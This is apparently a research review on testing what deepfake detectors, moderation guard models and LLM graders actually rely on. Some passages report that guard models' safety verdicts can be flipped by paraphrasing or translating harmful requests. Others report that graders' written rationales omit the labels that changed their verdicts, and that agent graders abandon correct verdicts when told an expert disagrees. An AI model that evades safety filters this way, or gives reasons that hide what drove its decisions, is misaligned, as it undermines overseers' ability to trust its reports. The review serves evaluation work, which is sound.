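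Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, made forgeries from recordings of 81 people wearing contact sensors. They found a larger loss, which depended on the type of forgery. The average heart-rate error was 3.1 beats per minute for real videos, 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for videos that gave the person's face someone else's movements.

Yang and colleagues also trained a detector that used only features from a pulse-estimation network. It separated real videos from swaps with an AUC of 0.89. The best simple measure of mismatch between the recovered and true pulse, which no deployed detector could compute, had an AUC of only 0.66 for the same task. The comparison is loose, because a network can combine many features, but much of the detector's performance could have come from cues other than a damaged pulse. The researchers did not test which cue their detector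 used.

### The case for talking faces

Talking-face generators animate a single photograph to match a sound recording. They use no video of a real person whose pulse could carry over into the output, and they are not designed to generate a pulse. Talking faces are therefore the most favourable case for a pulse-based detector.

Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *PulseGuard*, make this argument and test it on seven generators. They extracted a waveform from each video with RhythmFormer, a network trained to recover the pulse, and passed only that waveform to a small classifier. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.826 on celebrities who did not appear in the training videos. The AUC fell to 0.754 on average when the generator was also new to the classifier. An older pulse-based detector, DeepFakesON-Phys, had a reported AUC of 0.999 on face swaps but reached only 0.576 on these videos.

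Detection varied greatly between generators, from 0.937 for Real3DPortrait to 0.617 for IP-LAP. If a missing pulse were the cue, videos from all seven generators should have been fairly easy to detect, unless some happened to contain a pulse-like rhythm. Harraq and Aldwairi say they have not established that the cue is cardiac, and report that other ways of extracting a signal worked about as well.

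They also acknowledge a flaw in the sampling. They took windows from the whole length of each real video but only one window, usually the opening frames, from each fake. The real videos also ran at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 24 or 25. That difference does not seem to have inflated the result, because the AUC rose from 0.822 to 0.846 when the researchers converted all the videos to 30.

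A follow-up, *Complementary rPPG-Derived and Lip-Region Frequency Cues for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026), compared the waveform with the frequency content of the area around the lips. The lip measurements did as well as the waveform or better on six of the seven generators. Combining the two raised the AUC from about 0.83 to 0.89, so each contained some information that the other lacked. The researchers again declined to call the waveform cardiac.

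### Looking for the pulse in the wallpaper

In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi then ran the controls that earlier work had left out. They used videos made with 22 forgery methods from the Celeb-DF++ collection and five from the older FaceForensics++. Celeb-DF++ includes face swaps, talking faces and reenactments, which animate a photograph with movements from another person's video. The tests used only the first 160 frames of each video, real or fake.

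The table gives AUCs for detectors that use a CHROM trace. "Shuffled" means the frames were in random order, and the last two columns use only part of the face trace's frequency range.

| Fakes | Face | Background | Whole frame | Face, shuffled | Face, 0.7–4 Hz | Face, 4–12 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking faces | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.521 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| Reenactments | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.505 | 0.809 | 0.996 |
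| Face swaps | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.860 | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.798 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.637 |

For talking faces and reenactments, a patch of background worked as well as the face, so a heartbeat cannot explain that result. Shuffling the frames reduced every AUC to about chance, so the useful information lay in how colours changed over time, not in the colours themselves. In all four sets, frequencies above the heart-rate band were more useful than those within it.

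The extraction methods also did not rank as they would if detection relied on a pulse. On talking faces, RhythmFormer, the method built most specifically to recover a heartbeat, had the lowest AUC for finding fakes, at 0.869, compared with 0.931 for a plain green trace and 0.998 for CHROM.

Differences in file format could have produced a similar pattern, as they did for the image detectors that Grommelt and colleagues studied. Harraq and Aldwairi therefore gave the real and talking-face videos the same frame rate, resolution and encoding, and the AUC stayed at 0.986. Much heavier compression lowered it to 0.857, and retraining brought it back up to 0.931. A second implementation, with a different classifier and no shared code, gave similar results.

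#### Editing the trace

These comparisons show where the information is, but a detector might not use all of it. Harraq and Aldwairi therefore edited the traces and passed them to detectors already trained on talking faces. The videos ran at 25 frames per second, so the fastest pattern a trace can contain alternates from one frame to the next, at 12.5 Hz. Before any edit, the detectors misclassified 2% of each class.

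| Edit | Share of edited traces misclassified |
|---|---|
| Fakes: remove everything above 8 Hz | 97% |
| Fakes: remove everything above 4 Hz | 85% |
| Fakes: remove 12–12.5 Hz | 75% |
| Fakes: remove 4–12 Hz | 1.6% |
| Fakes: add an artificial pulse | 2.5% |
| Real: add noise at 12–12.5 Hz, at the level found in fakes | 99.8% |
| Real: add noise at 4–12 Hz, at the level found in fakes | 1% |
| Real: remove 0.7–4 Hz | 3.7% |
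| Real: remove 4.5–7.8 Hz (control) | 9.0% |
| Real: remove 7.8–11.1 Hz (control) | 15.7% |

The detectors relied mainly on rapid flicker. Frequencies from 12 to 12.5 Hz made up 26% of the power in traces from fake talking-face videos and 1.4% in traces from real videos. Removing this flicker made the detectors classify most fakes as real, and adding it made them classify almost every real video as fake, even though any pulse in the real trace was still there.

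A cue can be highly predictive even if a detector barely depends on it. The 4 to 12 Hz band alone separates real from fake videos almost perfectly, but removing it from the fakes changed hardly any verdicts because the faster flicker was enough to produce the same results.

A detector could treat flicker and a missing pulse as redundant cues, flagging any video that has flicker or lacks a pulse. Adding a pulse to a fake would not reveal this, because the flicker would remain. But removing the heart-rate band from real traces, which have little flicker, should then have caused many false flags. It caused fewer than removing either of two control bands of the same width. If the detector instead flagged only videos that had flicker and lacked a pulse, adding an artificial pulse should have let many fakes pass, but almost none did. Even when the added pulse had twice the power, only 6.2% passed.

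With RhythmFormer, by contrast, removing the heart-rate band made the detector misclassify 13.7% of real videos, compared with 5.1% and 1.4% for the control bands. This is a rough positive control, because it shows that the edit can affect a detector that depends on that band. PulseGuard uses RhythmFormer, so it may respond partly to something in the heart-rate range. This kind of detector was the weakest of the four on talking faces.

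#### Where the flicker comes from

To find out whether generators create the flicker, the researchers had two reenactment programs regenerate each of 199 real videos from its own first frame and movements. The person, scene and final encoding stayed the same. Detectors distinguished the copies from the originals with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.93 for one program, depending on how much of the picture it generated, and 0.77 and 0.90 for the other. When the first program rebuilt each frame from itself instead of from the first frame, the AUC was 0.58, with an interval that included chance.

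Animating a still picture therefore seems to add flicker, while rendering a face does not. The researchers tentatively suggest that the generator makes small colour errors in each frame that are unrelated to those in the next. Animation may not account for all of the flicker. The fastest flicker made up at most about 11% of the power in the regenerated copies, far less than in the talking-face fakes, so the generators' output or encoding software may have added the rest. The test sets were also small, with 32 to 34 clips per class.

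#### Real videos from somewhere else

The detectors had also learned to recognize how their real training videos were collected. Harraq and Aldwairi gave real videos from FaceForensics++ to the CHROM detector trained on talking faces, and it classified 99.1% of them as fake. It misclassified only 1% of another set of real videos, which had been collected the same way as its training videos. A classifier trained to separate real Celeb-DF videos from real FaceForensics++ videos did so perfectly, but it performed at chance when the labels were random.

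Detectors that don't look for a pulse can have this problem too. One built on the general-purpose model CLIP labeled 86% of the real FaceForensics++ videos fake. With either kind of detector, the explanation "no heartbeat found" would badly mislead someone whose genuine video comes from an unfamiliar camera or website.

Standard accuracy tests can hide such problems. In one common design, some real test videos also appear in training. A detector that combined RhythmFormer's waveform with lip measurements had an AUC of 0.929 under that design, but 0.634 when no one in the test set appeared in training.

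### An unreliable cue and an unused one

A detector said to read a pulse can fail because fakes now have one, or it may never have used the pulse at all. Press coverage tends to treat these as the same problem, but they call for different remedies. A detector that did rely on the pulse needs a better cue once fakes have one. If it never did, its past successes were not evidence that it read a heartbeat, and it may still catch fakes that have a perfect one.

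| Type of fake | Does the fake lack a normal pulse? | Did the detectors use the pulse? |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Not reliably. The electrocardiogram experiment found the driver's pulse in good swaps, and Yang and colleagues found a moderate loss. | Nobody has tested this by editing the pulse. For D’Amelio and colleagues, other frequencies were more useful in uncompressed video and generally less useful after compression. |
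| Reenactment | Often, judging by the large loss that Yang and colleagues measured in a related type of fake. | Probably little. Harraq and Aldwairi found that the background worked as well as the face, but edited no reenactment traces. |
| Talking face | Probably, but nobody has measured it. | Not appreciably for CHROM, according to Harraq and Aldwairi's edits. RhythmFormer may have used it a little. |

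The strongest evidence that a detector did not use the pulse therefore comes from talking faces, the type of fake for which the pulse argument is most plausible, while the evidence that the pulse has become unreliable comes from face swaps.

Harraq and Aldwairi did not run FakeCatcher itself. FakeCatcher compares many parts of the face, whereas the CHROM detectors in these tests used one trace per video. The real videos also had no sensor recordings. If compression had obscured the pulse in them, as it did for D'Amelio and colleagues, no classifier could have learned to use it. A detector trained on high-quality video might behave differently.

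### What remains of the claim

Good face swaps do contain pulse information, contrary to the claim that deepfakes have none. No one has proven that FakeCatcher works by reading blood flow, and its developers' own frequency test is evidence against it. Its benchmark accuracy may well be real, because it could be detecting flicker and other timing errors, which are useful signs of a fake as long as deepfakes still have them.

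The claim about consistency has better support. Blood reaches each part of the face at a slightly different time and strength, and a swap may copy the overall rhythm without this local pattern. The researchers who made the electrocardiogram recordings trained a network on maps of local blood-flow signals and got an AUC of 0.874 in a preliminary experiment on part of their data. This result is promising, but the maps come from the same colour changes as a CHROM trace, so they could also contain artifacts of swapping.

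An evaluator could test whether a detector uses local blood flow by editing real videos. The edit would delay the heart-rate component of the colour signal by a different fraction of a second in each part of the face, so that every part kept its pulse but the pulses no longer matched in timing. A sham edit would apply the same kind of delays to an equally wide frequency band above the heart rate. If the detector uses local blood flow, the first edit should cause it to label many more real videos as fake than the sham edit does.

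## Moderation classifiers: harmful meaning or surface wording

A text moderation classifier decides whether a post, a request to a chatbot or a chatbot's answer breaks a set of rules. Developers use the term "guard model" for a classifier that screens chatbot requests and answers. The simplest moderation tools look for words on a list, so they flag a question about how to kill a frozen program and miss a politely worded threat. Developers of newer models say their models judge what a text means.

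OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that "use reasoning to directly interpret a developer-provided policy", meaning written rules that each customer can change. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI says it wanted its guard to recognise unsafe intent rather than unsafe-looking vocabulary. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) concludes that LEG, a much smaller guard, does not rely on superficial cues in the wording.

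These statements contain two claims. One is that the verdict depends mainly on meaning and little on alarming words. The other, which OpenAI makes, is that the verdict comes from step-by-step reasoning the model writes out first.

### Two kinds of minimal pair

The evaluator needs texts whose meaning people have judged, because no program can measure harmful meaning the way it measures perplexity. Minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ as little as possible, can separate meaning from wording. Suppose a policy forbids help with damaging other people's property.

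- **Same alarming word, different meaning:** "How do I kill my neighbour's roses?" and "How do I kill the greenfly on my neighbour's roses?"
- **Same meaning, different wording:** "How do I kill my neighbour's roses?" and "How can I make sure next door's roses don't survive?"

A classifier that judges meaning should give the greenfly question a much lower score than the first question and score the two questions in the second pair about equally. There are four possible results.

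| Request becomes harmless, alarming word stays | Wording changes, meaning stays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| score falls | score stays | The classifier follows the meaning, or something that goes with it in these pairs. |
| score stays | score falls | It follows the alarming word. |
| score falls | score falls | It uses both, for example by flagging only harmful requests that contain an alarming word. |
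| score stays | score stays | It follows something that all the questions share, such as the topic, or it gives almost every text the same score. |

Scoring an unrelated harmless question helps to separate the two explanations in the last row.

Even the first pattern does not prove that a classifier understands meaning. The classifier may have learned that "greenfly" occurs in harmless gardening questions, and a program that adds up evidence from single words would lower the score too. Pairs that use the same words in a different order can rule this out, such as "Write a note that is cruel, not kind" and "Write a note that is kind, not cruel", because a classifier that ignores word order must give both the same score.

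For the second kind of pair, people who have not seen the scores should confirm that both versions are equally harmful. The evaluator should also reword harmless requests. If the scores for those requests change just as much, the classifier is sensitive to rewording in general rather than to the alarming word specifically.

Astroware used pairs of the first kind for training. For every subcategory of harm in its rules, it generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary. This is a sensible way to discourage reliance on alarming words, but the harmless requests have legitimate framings such as education or journalism, and the guard may have learned phrases that go with those framings. The smaller HaloGuard has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, where F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items flagged, on a scale from 0 to 100. That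 average cannot show whether the guard learned to recognize harmful meaning or those phrases.

### HateCheck and XSTest

HateCheck (2021), a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains hateful and harmless statements that share a slur or a swear word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises its first results, from two trained language models and two commercial services. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. But they wrongly flagged most cases in which people used a slur about their own group in a friendly or proud way, getting only about 18% to 40% right.

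XSTest (2024) does the same for requests to chatbots, using harmless prompts that contain words such as "kill". Recent guards do well on it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, and LEG reached an F1 of 92.91.

These results are good evidence that an alarming word alone rarely makes these guards flag a prompt. XSTest does not fully support the LEG developers' conclusion, however, because it does not reword harmful requests. A guard that flags only harmful requests that contain an alarming word, the third pattern in the table, could also pass.

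### Results for current guard models

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested how rewording affects six open guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each chatbot answer. Among answers that a guard had confidently scored as unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36% to 75%, depending on the guard. Among answers confidently scored as safe, the figure was below 1%.

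The figures for unsafe answers probably exaggerate the problem, because an answer counts if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each of 15 paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, 54% of answers would count. Some of the percentages also suggest very small samples (35.71%, for example, is 5 out of 14).

The paraphrases did not always keep the original meaning. The model that wrote them also checked them. On a standard test, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, although a much stricter setting raised this to 92%. One published paraphrase turns a formal sentence about people having to return to their "respective national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country". The safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, but many readers would also find the second version more hostile.

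Refusals make a cleaner test, because declining to answer is harmless however the chatbot phrases it. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The word "unsafe" may have caused the lower score.

Sabadin and colleagues ran newer guards on HateCheck and its multilingual version. They compared results on hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults with results on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. The table gives results for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models and for PolyGuard. The last column gives native speakers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful statements and their accuracy on harmless ones.

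| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

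The researchers tested five systems in eleven languages, and 51 of the 55 system-language pairs did reliably worse than native speakers. They conclude that all five systems still decide largely on form. That conclusion is too strong for the two guards in English, because both did far better on hate without marked words than another of the systems, a simple word list. The list can serve as a positive control because it certainly decides by vocabulary. In English it flagged 52.7% of the harmless statements and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

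A guard can also do worse than people because it misunderstands a statement, or because its rules differ from HateCheck's. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard judge requests to a chatbot under broad safety policies, so hate speech moderation is outside their intended task. The high rate of false flags is consistent with the guards responding to a cue that hateful and harmless statements share, such as the mention of a minority group, but the statements were not matched pairs, and only matched pairs could confirm this. The researchers disclose that they run or advise a company whose products detect harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in the conclusion that guards do worse than people.

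If a guard misses harmful text that contains no alarming words, that doesn't show that it relies on such words. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively, but these totals do not separate items with slurs from items without them. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide large "haircuts", a finance term for reductions that allow for risk, in a valuation of assets. A guard that classifies by meaning might still miss this request because it hasn't learned the term.

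#### Changing the policy instead of the text

An evaluator can test whether a model applies a written policy by keeping the text the same and changing the policy. For example, a question about killing a neighbour's roses should violate a policy against damaging property, but not one that forbids only threats against people. If the model flags the question under both policies, it may be applying a standard of harm other than the written policy.

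*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a test in which one criterion was harmful intent and another was whether a text would help someone do harm. When the two called for different verdicts, the models often failed to distinguish between them, and on one data set some models' accuracy on such pairs was below 0.1. The same models did well against that data set's original labels, so measuring accuracy on those labels alone would not have revealed the problem.

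### The same request in another language

Translating a request changes almost every word but should preserve its meaning, so it is an extreme version of the second kind of pair. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 requests, most of them harmful, to chat models in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and collected about 1.9 million answers. The study concerns the chat models' own refusals, not separate classifiers.

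A raw failure rate mixes several causes, so the researchers used a statistical model from educational testing. It estimates the probability of a safe answer as σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ turns any number into a probability. The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the chat model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is the request's difficulty in English, and γ is the general difficulty of the other language.
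- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

With α = 1, θ = 2 and all other parameters at zero, the probability of a safe answer is 88%. If translation adds γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the probability falls to 62%.

If refusals depended only on meaning, and the translations were perfect, δ, γ and τ would all be zero. They were not all zero, but a simple dependence on English vocabulary does not explain the results. A model that recognises harm mainly by familiar English words should be safest in English, yet 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

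Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it accounted for a few extreme cases, including one in which "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an institution unfamiliar to speakers of the target language. Even a correct translation of these requests may have lost some of what made the original alarming.

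Separate classifiers also perform differently across languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that one guard flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, but 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, the average AUC over nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one, but Arabic and Hindi hardly improved. The statements were not translations of one another, so part of the difference may come from how people wrote them. Native speakers did well on both the Arabic and Hindi statements, however, so these were understandable.

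The Hindi results also show why an evaluator needs to measure both false flags and misses. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, but it also missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, more than in any other language. A report of false flags alone would make it seem that Qwen3Guard treats Hindi speakers best.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Guards that reason before giving a verdict are slower and more expensive, which developers justify by claiming that they make better decisions. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested this claim by training the same networks on the same 127,465 examples with and without the reasoning. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter network that outputs only labels. The table gives average F1 over three tasks: recognising harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.

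| Network | Trained with reasoning | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard | not applicable | 82.90 |

The comparison on Llama is the most informative, because only the reasoning differed. Each figure averages three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4. If both standard deviations were 0.4, a 90% interval for the gain from reasoning would run from about −0.8 to +0.6 points, so a large gain is unlikely. LeanGuard also scored slightly higher than two published reasoning guards trained on the same examples (82.05 and 82.50), using roughly a hundredth of the computation of the smaller one. LeanGuard's network is newer and of a different type, so that comparison shows only that a small guard without reasoning can do as well.

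*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) provides similar evidence from a guard that replaces written reasoning with internal computation. This guard had fewer false positives on XSTest than Arbiter, which writes out its reasoning.

*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 reached an average F1 of 74.8 after training on labels with written critiques, compared with 72.3 after training on labels alone. But the model trained on critiques gives its verdict before writing a critique, so the critique cannot influence that verdict. Training on critiques may have helped the model learn, but the gain is not evidence that reasoning before a verdict helps.

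Na's result shows that written reasoning is unnecessary for good scores on these benchmarks. It may still help where the rules are complicated or change from one customer to the next. LeanGuard learned one fixed set of labels, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads a new policy each time, so the result says little about OpenAI's claim. (OpenAI itself concedes, according to TechInformed, that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks.)

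#### Whether a guard uses its own reasoning

The result also does not show that a particular reasoning guard's verdicts don't depend on the reasoning it writes. Two networks can reach equally good verdicts in different ways, so one may depend on its written reasoning even if another does just as well without writing any.

Na offers two pieces of evidence that the verdict comes before the reasoning, but neither is conclusive. First, when a reasoning guard generated its reasoning from scratch several times, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. But new reasoning about the same request will usually reach the same conclusion, so the verdict would rarely change even if it depended entirely on the reasoning. Second, a probe could read the verdict from the network's internal activity near the start of the reasoning, with about the same confidence as at the end. However, a verdict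 that a probe can read early is not necessarily final, as Huang and Chang's shape-counting network illustrates.

A direct test of whether a guard model uses its reasoning is to change the reasoning while keeping the request fixed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four earlier methods: asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. Paraphrasing serves as a control because it changes the words of the reasoning but not its conclusion. If inserted mistakes often change the verdict and paraphrases rarely do, the guard uses the content of its reasoning.

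Some guard models do not always follow their own written reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, or find nothing wrong with a request and then label it unsafe. Training on examples in which the verdict follows from the reasoning reduced both errors. But consistency between reasoning and verdict would not show that the reasoning determined the verdict, because a guard could also reach a verdict first and write reasoning to fit it.

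Models differ greatly in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, in tests outside moderation, removing a step of the reasoning changed the answers of most general-purpose models less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. A developer who claims that reasoning produces a guard's verdicts should therefore test this on the guard itself, using its customers' policies.

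## Language models as graders: stated criteria and hidden cues

Two texts appear to describe how a language model grades answers: the rubric, which lists the criteria it was given, and the rationale, which it writes to explain a score or verdict. Neither is evidence that the model uses a particular cue.

Zhang and Yang showed with their newer grader that scores may barely reflect the rubric, even when the grader gives a specific rationale for each one. Suppose a grader prefers answer A and explains that A is clearer than B. A may be clearer, but the grader might still have chosen B if the prompt had dated A to 1950.

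An evaluator can test whether labels affect a grader's verdict by labelling two answers, recording the verdict, then swapping the labels and running the grader again. The verdict shift rate is how often the preferred answer changes after the swap. The cue acknowledgment rate is how often the grader's rationale mentions the label.

### Labels that change verdicts

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, measured both rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They varied only a one-sentence label about each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". Other labels dated the response to 1950 or attributed it to a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source.

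On the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times out of 100 when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42 times. The researchers call this 30-point difference the verdict shift rate. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4.

The researchers define the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the difference between two totals is only the net shift. For example, if 40 of 100 verdicts move towards the answer labelled as recent and 10 move away, half the verdicts have flipped, but the net shift is 30 points.

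Both graders preferred the label "human" to "language model" and "language model" to "unknown" on both collections. The 12 net shifts behind this ranking range from 3 to 22 points, and half are 5 points or less, which is too small to be statistically significant with 100 pairs, even if no verdict moved the other way. The consistent direction suggests a real preference, but the smaller gaps are unreliable individually. Neither grader mentioned a label in any rationale.

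*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, again with 100 pairs per condition. The table shows some of the results. A positive shift favours the first label named.

| Labels | Material | Grader | Net shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
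| recent, old | ELI5 | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| recent, old | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| recent, old | stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| human, language model | stories | Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| educated, uneducated | stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| male, female | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | −2 | 0% |
| Black, White | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

The title is too strong, because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 often mentioned the date or the author's education when grading factual answers. But mentioning a label and using it were only loosely connected. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories depended heavily on the date, which its rationales never mentioned. Qwen3 brought up ethnicity in almost half its rationales on ELI5, yet the label had little or no net effect on its verdicts. (GPT-4o's recency figures are identical in the two articles, so the second may have reused the first study's runs.)

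The prompt partly explains why rationales rarely mention the labels. It asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, in a format that put the verdict before the reason. If a model follows that format, its rationale cannot have influenced its verdict. Even so, an auditor who read all 200 rationales GPT-4o wrote in the recency test on ELI5 would have found no sign of a label that changed at least 30 verdicts.

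A grader that ignores a label has no reason to mention it, so a high acknowledgment rate isn't necessarily good either. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues nevertheless write that a faithful grader should combine a low shift rate with a high acknowledgment rate. It would be more useful to compare how often rationales mention the label when the verdict changed and when it didn't.

### Verdicts that change without a swap

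Graders sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose an evaluator swaps the labels on 1,000 pairs and 18% of the verdicts change, but 10% also change when the evaluator reruns the same prompts without the swap. The swap then accounts for about 80 extra changes, fewer than half of the 180 observed. Without the rerun, the evaluator might have attributed all 180 to the swap.

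The 8 points measure extra changes in verdicts, which can understate how strongly a label pushes a close decision. Suppose the grader picks the first answer in a pair with probability p under one labelling and q under the other. Swapping the labels changes the verdict with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Rerunning the grader with the same labels changes it with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two labellings. The difference is (p − q)².

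If a label moves the probability from 60% to 40%, for example, the swap adds only 4 points to the rate of changed verdicts, although the net shift is 20 points. A small excess over the rerun rate therefore means the label seldom reverses a firm preference, but it may still matter in many close decisions. The evaluator should also report the net shift. Random changes make the net shift less precise, but they tend to cancel out, so there is no need to subtract the rerun rate.

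*The Silent Judge* included no reruns. Its largest net shifts, such as GPT-4o's 30 points, are too large to be due to chance, but the smaller ones might not be. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token and should make its output repeatable.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four graders ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, through one cloud platform. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator therefore can't use one grader's baseline for another.

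Published flip rates also measure different things. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times per question and reports that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so this figure includes the effect of any preference for the answer shown first. If 14% of the verdicts on a question are in the minority and there are no ties, two runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). A label swap compares two runs, so its baseline should be the rate at which two runs disagree when the labels stay the same.

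### Filenames and claims of authorship

Repeated scoring can separate a small label effect from noise. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. Each grader scored each text 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_ChatGPT.md". He asked for only a number, so there were no rationales to examine.

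The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, or smaller. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models, all three graders scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named a language model than when it named a person. These effects are much weaker than the largest ones in Marioriyad and colleagues' studies, though filenames and explicit statements about the author are different cues.

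An evaluator who tested for bias using only the average score would have missed larger effects on individual texts. When the filename contained "Chen" rather than "Sergey", Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Averaged over all four texts, its scores were only 0.05 points lower.

The filename's effect also depended on how the grader received it. For the exam answer, labelling the file as Claude's raised a Claude grader's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. When the grader opened an uploaded file, the same label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. Popov describes this comparison as exploratory because it involved one text, but it suggests that evaluators should deliver labels the same way the deployed system does.

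An authorship label can affect a grader's rating even if the true author makes no difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models choose 20 ideas for a story from a list of 200, then rate each other's choices. Because the models wrote no text, none could favour its own style. The researchers paired a grader's own selection with another model's that it had rated almost equally, and presented each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

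The "own" label raised average ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, depending on the criterion. All ten graders gave higher ratings under that label. Actually having made the selection had no detectable effect on a grader's ratings.

### Graders that can check the work

An agent grader has tools for inspecting the work it grades. It might query a database or run a program's tests before deciding whether another AI system completed a task. Because it can gather direct evidence, it should have less reason to rely on a label or note.

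*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four graders on tasks involving databases, files, web searches, command-line work and software repair. Each grader judged a piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The grader then judged the same work three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The main measure was the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

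| Grader | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Accuracy without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% |

The most accurate grader without the note was therefore also the most easily swayed by it. (The percentages in the middle column pool the published counts for all five kinds of task.)

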